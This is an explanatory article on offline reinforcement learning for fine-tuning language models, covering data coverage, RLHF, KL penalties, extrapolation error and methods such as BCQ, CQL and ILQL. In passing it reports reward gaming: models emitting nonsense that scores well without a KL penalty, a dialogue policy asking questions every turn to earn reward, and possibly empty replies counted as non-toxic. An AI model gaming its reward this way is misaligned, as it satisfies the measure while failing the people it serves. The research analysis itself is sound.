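# Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fine-Tuning and Aligning Language Models, and the Problem of Data Coverage

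## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what coverage means

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the action, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Usually the system gathers its own experience as it learns. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the system on a record of past decisions and their results, perhaps gathered by an older system or a group of people, without letting it try anything new during training.

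Developers of language models often work in this setting. After training a model on a very large amount of text, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to make it, for example, answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Much of that smaller dataset consists of judgements people made earlier about answers written by a person or an earlier model. As fine-tuning changes the model, it begins to produce answers that nobody has judged and that are unlike those in the dataset. Researchers use the term *coverage* for how well a dataset represents the answers that matter, and much of the theory of the subject depends on it.

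### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual formal setup, which consists of states (the situations), actions, a rule for how an action in one state leads to the next state, and a reward for each action. A language model fits this setup in two ways.

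The finer-grained way treats each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, as a separate action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the current text with the new token added to the end.

The coarser way treats the whole response as a single action and the prompt as the state. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which one situation is followed by one action and one reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adopts this framing and justifies it by the absence of randomness between tokens. The set of actions is then finite but enormous, because every possible string of tokens is a separate action.

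Both framings give the same probability to a response. If the response y to a prompt x consists of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, then a policy π gives it the probability

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This product looks harmless, but it is the reason long responses are so much harder to cover than short ones.

### Rewards from comparisons

A *reward*, written r(x, y), is a number that measures how well the response y answers the prompt x. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people's numerical ratings are often poorly calibrated, and that rating takes more mental effort than comparing. So the most common form of feedback is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred.

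Getting from comparisons back to rewards requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses a and b to the prompt x, it puts the probability that a rater prefers a at

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))).

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

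The model is convenient but not especially realistic. It excludes circular preferences, in which people favour a over b, b over c, and c over a. It also treats disagreement among raters as noise, although raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three projects with agreement rates between 63% and 77%. They also give an example where comparisons mislead. An evaluator always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognise its merit and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B's average value is 4.

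### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for turning such comparisons into a better model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Casper and colleagues divide it into three steps:

1. Collecting feedback. Developers draw responses from a starting model, and people compare them.
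2. Fitting a reward model. A second network learns to score responses. Training adjusts it until the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network's scores in place of r, gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible.
3. Optimising the policy. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

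The *behaviour policy*, μ, is whatever produced the responses in the dataset. The *reference policy*, π₀, is the model before preference training, and step 3 discourages the trained model from moving far from it. Some theoretical papers assume the two policies are the same. In practice they often differ, because developers download preference datasets that other people built from other models' answers.

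Step 3 measures straying with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts its probability on responses that are unlikely under π₀. It is not a distance, though engineers sometimes call it one, as Lambert acknowledges in a correction to a lecture. Swapping the two policies gives a different number. The order also matters in practice, as Song and colleagues point out. The formula averages over the trained model's own responses, so computing it requires drawing new responses from that model. The swapped version needs only responses from the reference policy, which a developer can collect beforehand.

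Step 3 maximises the average score from the reward model minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β penalises divergence more heavily. Casper and colleagues report that without such a penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense that happens to score well.

### Offline, off-policy and on-policy

Standard RLHF is a mixture of offline and online learning, because step 2 uses fixed data and step 3 draws new samples. Song and colleagues classify it as online because the responses in step 3 are new. However, the scores for those responses are still based on the old human judgements, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. An agent that tries a new move in a video game sees what actually happens, whereas a language model that tries a new response gets only the reward model's prediction of what a person would have thought of it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding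 the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the online method and its offline rival start from the same preference pairs, so it is not obvious that new samples should help.

Other writers use "online" in a stronger sense. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes an online setting in which a human compares two responses drawn from the current policies in each round. Real projects often fall between offline learning and this kind of online learning, with developers collecting a new batch of labels periodically as the policy changes.

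A reinforcement learning method is *on-policy* if it learns from actions that the current policy took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines a method as *off-policy* if it learns about one policy from data that a different policy generated. Off-policy learning need not be offline. Levine and colleagues describe the classic arrangement, in which an agent stores its experience in a growing buffer and trains on all of it. The old entries are off-policy, but the agent keeps adding new ones, so if it overrates an action, it will eventually try that action and get a worse result than it predicted. Offline training removes this check because the dataset never changes. The behaviour policy that generated the data may also be unknown, and the trained policy acts in the environment only after training has finished.

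People who fine-tune language models use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes in the RLHF Book's *Definitions* that the term can refer to responses from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint just before preference training began. By that usage, a developer can collect an "on-policy" dataset once and then train on it offline. Under the strict meaning, the responses stop being on-policy as soon as the model's weights change, and the model moves further from the version that generated them with every update.

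### Why train offline at all

The most obvious reason to train offline is that it takes less computation. In step 3, the developer must generate text from a model that keeps changing and score every response with a reward model, which is often a large language model too. PPO may add another network to predict future reward. Offline methods need none of this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that methods of this family have simpler code, need less computation and make experiments easier.

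Developers also hope that a fixed dataset will make training more stable. Casper and colleagues report that the results of reinforcement learning with deep networks depend heavily on the starting conditions and are hard for other researchers to reproduce. They attribute this partly to the policy's random exploration, which determines the data it learns from next. A fixed dataset removes this source of instability, but steadier training doesn't necessarily make the resulting model reliable.

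A company with a chatbot already has logs of conversations, ratings and what users did next, and it makes sense to use them. Levine and colleagues make the general case for learning from existing data with fields such as healthcare and driving, where trying out a half-trained policy is expensive or dangerous. They argue that large datasets could improve decision-making as they improved image recognition. Casper and colleagues are more wary of free data from users, which can be biased or even deliberately poisoned.

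### Coverage as a ratio

Take a policy of interest π, for instance the one that a developer would like to end up with. Coverage compares how often π would give a response with how often the behaviour policy gave it:

π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

A ratio near 1 means the response is about as common in the data as it would be under π. A high ratio means poor coverage.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a tax form, and only three responses are possible: generic advice (A), a refusal (B), and a correct worked answer (C). The behaviour policy nearly always gives A, while the desired policy gives C four times out of five.

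| Response | Behaviour policy | Desired policy | Ratio | Expected count in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 900 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 99 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.80 | 800 | 1 |

A developer who samples 1,000 responses from the behaviour policy should expect one C. The chance of getting none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the dataset contains no judgement of C, the response that the desired policy gives most of the time. How the trained model treats C then depends on how the network happens to generalise from A and B.

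If C appears at all, it probably appears in only one comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who compares C with a response whose reward is 1 lower will pick the worse response 27% of the time. The developer needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing C at all, and about 100,000 to collect 100 judgements of it.

A standard way to estimate results under one policy using data from another is to weight each recorded response by its ratio. The estimate is right on average, provided that μ gives some probability to everything π might do. But in the example, each C would count 800 times, so the estimate would vary greatly depending on whether the sample contained zero, one or two of them. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by the average squared weight, which here is about 640. By that measure, the 1,000 responses give less information than two drawn from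 the desired policy.

The situation is worse if μ gives C zero probability, because the ratio then has no finite value and collecting more data from the same source cannot help. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates this condition, missing support, from thin overlap because only thin overlap is a matter of sample size. Support can be missing even though a language model in principle gives every string of tokens some tiny probability. Many systems cut off the least likely tokens when they generate text, and a logged agent may never have had access to a particular tool.

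### Global and single-policy coverage

Theorists turn the ratio into a condition by requiring that it never exceed some constant. This constant appears in their guarantees, and a larger one means a weaker guarantee or a need for more data. Some papers call the same idea *concentrability*. It matters a great deal which policies the condition has to hold for.

*Global coverage* requires a single constant that holds for every policy training could return. In the tax example, some policy always answers C, and its ratio is 1 / 0.001, so the constant must be at least 1,000 no matter which policy the developer wants. Real text requires a far larger constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 200 tokens long, there are so many possible responses that the behaviour policy must give at least one of them a probability below 1 in 10⁹³⁹. If training could return any policy, the constant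 would have to be larger than 10⁹³⁹. No real training run can reach every policy, which is one reason theorists argue about which set of policies to consider.

*Single-policy coverage* requires the ratio to stay below a constant only for the one good policy that the developer hopes to match. If the desired policy in the tax example favoured B instead, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001, its worst ratio would be about 9, compared with 1,000 for global coverage of the same data. The dataset would describe the good policy quite well but contain almost nothing about a policy that always chooses C. Training could still shift towards C, so a learner that relies on single-policy coverage needs some form of pessimism, meaning that it gives a response a lower score the less evidence the dataset contains about that response.

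Song and colleagues also define an intermediate condition, local coverage, which concerns every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. It suits RLHF, where the penalty in step 3 is meant to keep the model close to the reference policy. But this keeps the model near the data only if the reference policy resembles the behaviour policy. KL divergence is also an average, so it can be modest even when the model gives a few responses far higher probability than the reference policy does.

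All of these conditions depend on the single worst response, so one unusual response can make the constant very large. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more forgiving measure called the coverage profile, which is the share of a policy's probability that falls on responses with a ratio of at least N. In the original tax example, the profile at N = 100 is 0.8, all of the probability that the desired policy gives to C. If the desired policy gave C a probability of only 0.01, C's ratio would still be 10, but a developer could reasonably ignore it.

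None of these quantities is easy to measure. Computing the ratio requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are unknown when people or an unidentified mix of models wrote the dataset.

### Why length matters

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its ratio is the product of their ratios, and small differences compound. Suppose the desired policy is 5% more likely than the behaviour policy to choose each token of a response, with a probability of, say, 0.63 against 0.60. Over 200 tokens (a couple of paragraphs), the ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. The behaviour policy would therefore produce that exact response 17,000 times less often than the desired policy, even though the two differ little at each token. Over 400 tokens, the ratio is about 300 million.

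The same compounding affects the weighting method. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues show that if the token ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight of a whole sequence is the average squared weight of one token raised to the power of the sequence length. An average of 1.05 per token again becomes about 17,000 after 200 tokens. By the rule of thumb above, it would then take about 17,000 logged responses to match one response from the new policy.

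These figures are worse than those for many real datasets. Two policies usually give most tokens nearly the same probability, and if they differ by 5% at 20 of the 200 tokens, the ratio is only 2.7. Ratios below 1 at some tokens also offset ratios above 1 at others. More important, the calculation treats two paraphrases as unrelated responses. A network trained on one good explanation of a tax rule will probably recognise another in different words, even if the behaviour policy is very unlikely to produce that exact wording.

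There is some experimental evidence that long sequences need not lead to poor coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models to imitate data from a graph reasoning task and varied the length of the sequences. At the end of training, the KL divergence between the data and the model grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile showed no dependence on length. This is only limited reassurance about preference training, which deliberately pushes the policy away from its data, whereas imitation pulls the two distributions together.

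### Prompts need coverage too

Everything so far has taken the prompt as given. A dataset can cover the responses to its own prompts well and still contain nothing about the questions users will ask next year. The usual definitions of coverage do not account for this. Song and colleagues take the largest ratio only over prompts that the prompt distribution can produce, and Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that training and the later task draw prompts from the same distribution. Casper and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in practice, because the conversations people have with models while giving feedback are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution well.

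Prompts have their own coverage ratio, which is multiplied by the ratio for responses. If tax questions make up 2% of what users ask but 0.02% of the dataset, the prompt ratio is 100. Multiplying that by the ratio of 800 for response C gives a combined ratio of 80,000.

Drawing new responses from the model does not improve prompt coverage, which requires new prompts. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the online and offline methods both take prompts from a fixed dataset and differ only in where the responses come from.

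In a long conversation, the two kinds of coverage are linked. A user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so a model that has learned to answer differently will receive follow-up questions that the old model never got. Similarly, when an agent uses software tools, one unfamiliar command can lead to a screen that appears nowhere in the logs.

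## From early offline reinforcement learning to text, up to 2022

Researchers studied reinforcement learning from fixed data, which they called batch reinforcement learning, long before anyone applied it to language models. Most of them worked on control problems such as robotics and games, where each action changes the situation the system faces next. A policy for such a problem has to account for rewards that arrive many steps later, so the learner has to estimate them. This estimate was the main weakness of early offline methods.

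### Batch reinforcement learning and concentrability

The estimate is usually a *value function*. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if a system takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The total weights a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If Q is accurate, the system only has to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

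Q-learning estimates these values from recorded steps. Each record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The reward comes from the data, and the second term is the algorithm's current estimate of the highest return achievable from s′. Any policy could have produced the record, so Q-learning is off-policy. The batch version, fitted Q-iteration, fits Q to the whole dataset, recomputes the targets with the new Q, and repeats. Levine and colleagues trace this version to papers from 2005.

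Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári analysed a close relative of this procedure in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008). Each round of fitting leaves some error, which training keeps small only on average over the states in the data, but the final policy may spend its time in different states. Their *concentrability* condition limits this mismatch by comparing, for every possible sequence of policies, how often the sequence would reach a state after m steps with how often the data contain that state. These ratios may grow with m, but their discounted sum must stay finite. The policy's shortfall is then at most the fitting error times a factor that grows with the concentrability constant and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

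Global coverage is the one-step counterpart of concentrability. If a whole response counts as a single action, there are no later states, and a version of concentrability that includes actions becomes a bound on π(y | x) / μ(y | x) for every policy π.

The condition is too demanding to offer much practical reassurance. Twelve years later, Levine and colleagues wrote that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy from offline learning. They instead assumed that the data covered the high-reward behaviour well enough.

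### Extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the main practical failure of offline reinforcement learning *extrapolation error*. It occurs when a value function assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are not in the data.

1. The network outputs a value for every action in s′, including actions that the behaviour policy never took there. No recorded reward constrains those outputs, so some are too high and others too low.
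2. The target uses the maximum over all actions. Outputs that are too low rarely matter, because another action has a higher value. Outputs that are too high often become the maximum, so the target is too high on average even if the errors themselves average zero.
3. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the inflated target, although the action a does appear in the data. In later updates, Q(s, a) contributes to the target for the state before s, and the error spreads backwards.

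The overestimate grows with the number of actions. A simple video game might have 8 actions, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest of 8 estimates will exceed the true value by about 1.4 standard deviations, and the highest of 20,000 by about 4. If each of 30 tokens adds an error of 4 standard deviations and γ is 0.99, the estimate at the start of the response will be about 100 standard deviations too high. Real errors are correlated, so this figure is only illustrative.

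Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help an online learner, because it encourages exploration. Offline, the error stays.

They tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard algorithm that trains a value network together with a policy network that seeks high values. They compared an agent that never acted during training with the agent that collected its data, using three datasets:

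- *Final buffer*: all 1 million steps from another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse.
- *Concurrent*: the steps of an agent that was still learning. Both agents trained on the same data at the same time.
- *Imitation*: 1 million steps from a trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the data-collecting agent on all three datasets. In the concurrent experiment, the gap appeared in every trial, even though the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. One agent's own behaviour produced that data, so the data included that agent's mistakes. On the expert's data, the offline agent quickly began to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overrated them. The value estimates were unstable even on the diverse dataset.

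Hopper's actions are continuous, so a dataset can never contain them all. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on several Atari games, even though these have only a short list of actions. With data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy.

Levine and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated running robot whose performance improved and then collapsed as training continued. They call this effect "unlearning" and attribute it to training targets that become less accurate with each round. Larger datasets did not generally prevent it, although it resembles ordinary overfitting.

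Offline Q-learning doesn't always fail. Levine and colleagues also cite a robot that learned to grasp objects this way from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online practice improved it considerably.

Unfamiliar states are a separate problem. One unusual choice may take a policy to a state unlike any in the data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that receives the correct action for every recorded state and errs at a rate ε on similar states. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can also collect correct labels for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as Hε. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, those terms are 40 and 0.2. In text, each token becomes part of the next state, so an odd phrase early in a response can also make later mistakes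 more likely.

### Staying near the data, or lowering the values of unseen actions

One standard remedy is to restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues did this in batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) by training a generative model to imitate the actions in the dataset. In each state, this model generates several candidate actions, a second network may adjust them slightly, and the system takes the one with the highest Q. BCQ reduces to imitating the data if there is only one candidate and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning if candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

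BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on all the tasks, including one where that policy chose 30% of its actions at random. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the expert's data. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simplified version, with a table of values in place of a network, finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided that each action has a fixed result and the data consist of complete sequences. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy. Text meets the first requirement within a response, since adding a token always has the same result, but the user's next message is less predictable.

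Other methods penalise the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues point out that this can penalise a policy even for choosing actions the data cover well. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among ten replies. The data then cover all ten, and a learner could safely settle on the best one. But always giving that reply has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, so the penalty pushes the policy back towards random choice. A *support constraint* avoids this by limiting only the probability that the policy gives to actions the behaviour policy almost never takes. KL penalties are easier to compute, however, and they became the usual choice for text. Any such restriction can also limit performance when the behaviour policy is poor, since every policy close to it may be poor too.

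The other standard remedy leaves the policy free and lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = error against the Q-learning target + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions).

The added term lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. These effects cancel where the two sets of actions coincide, but an unseen action with a high estimated value is only lowered. Lowering values alone makes the learned Q a lower bound on the true value of every action. Also raising the values of recorded actions gives a tighter estimate, but the lower bound then holds only for the policy's average value, and the method may overestimate the values of actions that are common in the data. The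 method is a form of pessimism, an approach for which theorists proved guarantees for preference data in 2023.

Levine and colleagues also describe a more direct form of pessimism. The developer trains several value networks and subtracts a penalty where their estimates differ, assuming they will differ most for unfamiliar actions. This works only if the difference is a good measure of the error.

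### Dialogue logs and the pretrained model

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. The chatbots were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers used in today's language models, and were trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations.

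Users could vote on replies but rarely did, so the researchers calculated rewards from the text of the conversations. They rewarded laughter (the number of "ha"s), positive tone in the user's messages, long conversations, long user messages, replies similar in meaning to what the user had written, and questions from the chatbot. Because these rewards came from stored text, the researchers could invent a new one after collecting the data and train on it without running more conversations.

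They then maximised

average total reward / c − KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a pretrained dialogue model and c is a constant. Multiplying everything by c gives the objective from step 3 of RLHF, with c in the role of β. The difference is that RLHF samples new responses and scores them, whereas Jaques and colleagues optimised the objective by Q-learning on the logs. To do this, they divided the penalty among the tokens, so that choosing token t contributes

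r/c + log π₀(t | text so far) − log π(t | text so far).

The middle term penalizes tokens that are improbable under the pretrained model. The penalty is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. The last term rewards the policy for varying its choices. A variant called Ψ-learning also replaces the maximum in the target with a smoother function, which reduces overestimation. As a further precaution, the researchers ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest output.

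Without the KL penalty, the policy quickly moved away from the pretrained model and kept moving further from it. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" This behavior probably had two causes. The learner may have overrated unfamiliar strings of words, and it also earned a real reward for asking questions, whether or not they made sense. The penalty helps with both problems, so we can't tell from this experiment how much damage extrapolation error did by itself.

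Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with 45,179 exchanges. In both studies, paid raters chatted with the resulting models and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows the totals. The two studies used different raters and conversations, so the columns are not directly comparable.

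| Method | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a KL penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| The same, with the lowest of several value estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| BCQ adapted to text | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Ψ-learning with a KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Pretrained model without reinforcement learning | not reported | 16.03 |

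The KL penalty clearly beat the other offline methods, while taking the lowest value estimate made little difference. But the pretrained model scored higher than all of these methods in 2020, and the researchers report in a footnote to the 2019 paper that rated quality did not improve over the pretrained model. Users reacted more positively to the trained models according to the automatic measures, but the ratings suggest that those measures left out much of what makes a conversation good, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge.

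Repetition was a large part of the problem. The diversity rating fell from 4.05 for the pretrained model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the two models with a KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the models to concentrate on a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. When they trained models on one reward at a time, the model rewarded for avoiding repetition did best, with a total score of 15.48, compared with 14.53 for the model trained on users' votes.

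The KL penalty kept the policy close to the pretrained model rather than to the more than 40 models that had written the logged replies. Jaques and colleagues reasoned that a pretrained model represents plausible language better than anything they could learn from their small set of logs. That is reasonable, but a fluent reply can avoid the penalty even if no user reacted to anything like it.

### GOLD

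Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He avoided learned values in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). Their method, GOLD, learns from human-written texts without ratings, for tasks such as summarisation and translation. It uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of recorded tokens in proportion to an estimated reward. Researchers later applied policy gradients to logged code.

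Off-policy training ordinarily weights each token by the ratio π/μ, but μ, the probability that a human writer would choose that token, is unknown. GOLD treats μ as constant and weights each token by the current model's probability for it, so unusual wordings in the human texts have less influence than in ordinary fine-tuning. GOLD does not estimate the value of tokens outside the data, so it avoids the error that the maximum causes in Q-learning, but it gets no direct evidence about alternatives that the human writers did not choose.

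### Implicit language Q-learning

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a method that keeps the long-term planning of Q-learning but is nearly as simple as supervised fine-tuning. Their method, ILQL, adapts implicit Q-learning, an earlier algorithm for control problems. It treats each token as an action and all the text so far as the state h.

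ILQL addresses extrapolation error at its source, the maximum in the target. Ideally, that maximum would include only tokens the behaviour policy might choose. ILQL approximates it by learning a second function, V(h), from recorded tokens alone. The loss for V is

average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(h, a) − V(h).

The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. So when Q is above V, the squared error has weight τ, and when Q is below V, it has weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and V becomes the average Q of the recorded tokens. With a higher τ, underestimates get more weight than overestimates, and V moves towards the highest Q among the recorded tokens. Statisticians call the resulting value an *expectile*.

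Suppose that 10% of the recorded choices in similar situations have a Q of 1 and the rest have a Q of 0. V is then 0.1 for τ = 0.5, about 0.21 for τ = 0.7, and 0.5 for τ = 0.9, and it approaches 1 as τ does. The calculation never requires the value of an unrecorded token.

The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

average of (r + γV(h′) − Q(h, a))²,

where h′ is the text after the token and any reply from the user. Separating Q from V stops the learner from mistaking luck for skill. A dull question may occasionally get a wonderful answer. Q averages over the answers to that question, and V then favours questions that do well on average.

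This protects the training of Q and V, but generation creates another opening for error. ILQL generates text with the help of a language model that has learned to imitate the dataset, and this model gives small probabilities to many tokens that never appeared in a given context. If Q happens to be high for one of them, ILQL might choose it. Snell and colleagues therefore added a conservatism term, based on conservative Q-learning:

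−α × average of log( exp(Q(h, a)) / Σ exp(Q(h, a′)) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Reducing this term raises the Q of the recorded token relative to all the others. It has the same form as the standard loss for predicting the next token, so it adds little computation.

During generation, ILQL adjusts the imitating model's probabilities:

π(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h) × exp(w × (Q(h, a) − V(h))).

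The multiplier w sets how strongly the learned values influence the text. Suppose the imitating model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and another 0.05, and that Q − V is −0.1 for the common token and 0.5 for the rare one. With w = 0, the common token is 12 times as likely. With w = 4, the two are almost equally likely, and with w = 8, the rare token is about 10 times as likely. A developer can change w without retraining. But a large w can turn a small error in Q into a large change in behaviour, and it makes the policy's ratio to μ much higher.

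### ILQL's results

Snell and colleagues used the 2019 language model GPT-2 small to compare ILQL with three simpler methods: fine-tuning on all the data, fine-tuning only on the examples with the highest rewards, and single-step reinforcement learning, which is ILQL with τ = 0.5. Single-step reinforcement learning estimates how well the behaviour policy would do after each token and prefers tokens with higher estimates. It cannot account for the fact that the new policy may also make better choices later.

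Wordle shows why that matters. Players have six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learn after each attempt which letters were right. The researchers built a dataset from three artificial players. The best player contributed 9% of the games. Another, with 45.5%, opened with the same two strong guesses and then repeated them for the remaining turns. A mediocre player contributed the rest. Strong openings therefore usually led to bad results in the data. Single-step learning tended to undervalue them, and ILQL did so less often. The researchers also used 214,930 human games from Twitter, reconstructing the guesses from the posted colours. On these games, with one point deducted for each wrong guess, ILQL scored −2.13, single-step learning −2.23 and ordinary fine-tuning −2.61.

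In a test closer to conversation, the model asked questions about a picture it could not see, and a simulator answered them. The model lost a point for each turn until the dialogue identified the picture well enough. A second version of the reward also subtracted 2 points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no", and a third penalised a wider range of uninformative answers.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
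|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the best examples | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning on all examples | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL had no advantage on the standard reward, because the people in the dataset were already asking questions that suited that reward. ILQL's advantage grew as the reward moved further from what those people had been trying to do. The dataset contained many yes/no questions, but also enough open ones for ILQL to learn to prefer them.

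Snell and colleagues tried several other methods with the yes/no penalty. Per-token conservative Q-learning scored −7.32. Their version of Ψ-learning, the method that had done well for Jaques and colleagues, scored −10.05 and often produced incomprehensible text, though they acknowledge that more tuning might have helped. CHAI, an earlier method that assigns values to whole messages, matched ILQL's score of −5.57 but took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5.1 for ILQL. A policy they trained from ILQL's values using GOLD scored −7.58.

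These are the best results from several settings of each method. ILQL reached −5.57 by always choosing the token with the highest Q and ignoring the imitating model. With the same τ and w = 4, it scored −6.65. The simulator made it easy to find the best setting, but a developer with only logs would have to choose one before seeing how the policy behaves.

The last task was to write replies on Reddit, with 4 million comments as training data. An automatic filter gave 0 points to harmless replies, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones. ILQL and single-step learning both scored a perfect 0, compared with −0.74 for fine-tuning on harmless comments and −3.51 for fine-tuning on everything. Snell and colleagues argue that a model trained only on good examples never learns what to avoid. Human raters also found ILQL's replies toxic less often. They judged none of 164 toxic at w = 32 and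 4 of 164 at w = 4, compared with 12 of 158 for fine-tuning on harmless comments and 43 of 159 for fine-tuning on everything.

The perfect scores came with less variety and probably less usefulness. Raters found the replies at w = 4 more diverse than those at w = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. A measure of word overlap with the human replies fell from 8 at w = 4 to 0.35 at w = 32. For single-step learning at w = 32, both this measure and a measure of similar meaning were zero. This suggests that the model may have been producing empty replies, which would count as non-toxic.

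Snell and colleagues also hoped that ILQL would combine good parts of different conversations into one better than any single example. This is easy to picture in a board game, where many games pass through the same position. Two long conversations almost never contain exactly the same text, so the network has to recognise that they have reached a similar point. Coverage then depends on how well the network generalises, as well as on what the dataset contains.

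ILQL needed three transformer networks during training and two during generation, and training took about twice as long as standard fine-tuning. Value-based methods remained a minority approach for language models in 2025 and 2026, when most developers used DPO and its relatives or policy-gradient methods. Rawat likewise pairs RLHF with direct optimisation in the 2026 survey's chapter on human feedback.

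## Reward models trained on fixed comparisons, 2022 and 2023

ILQL and similar methods learned only from logs. Most chatbot developers instead used RLHF, in which the policy generates new responses as it learns. But the reward model that scores those responses learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so this part of RLHF is offline.

The danger resembles extrapolation error, in which a value function overrates actions missing from the data. A reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses and underrates others. Step 3 of RLHF searches for high-scoring responses, so it makes the overrated ones more likely. Unlike the value function in offline Q-learning, a reward model doesn't learn from its own estimates, so its errors don't grow from one round of training to the next, but a longer search in step 3 still finds larger errors.

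### Measuring overoptimisation

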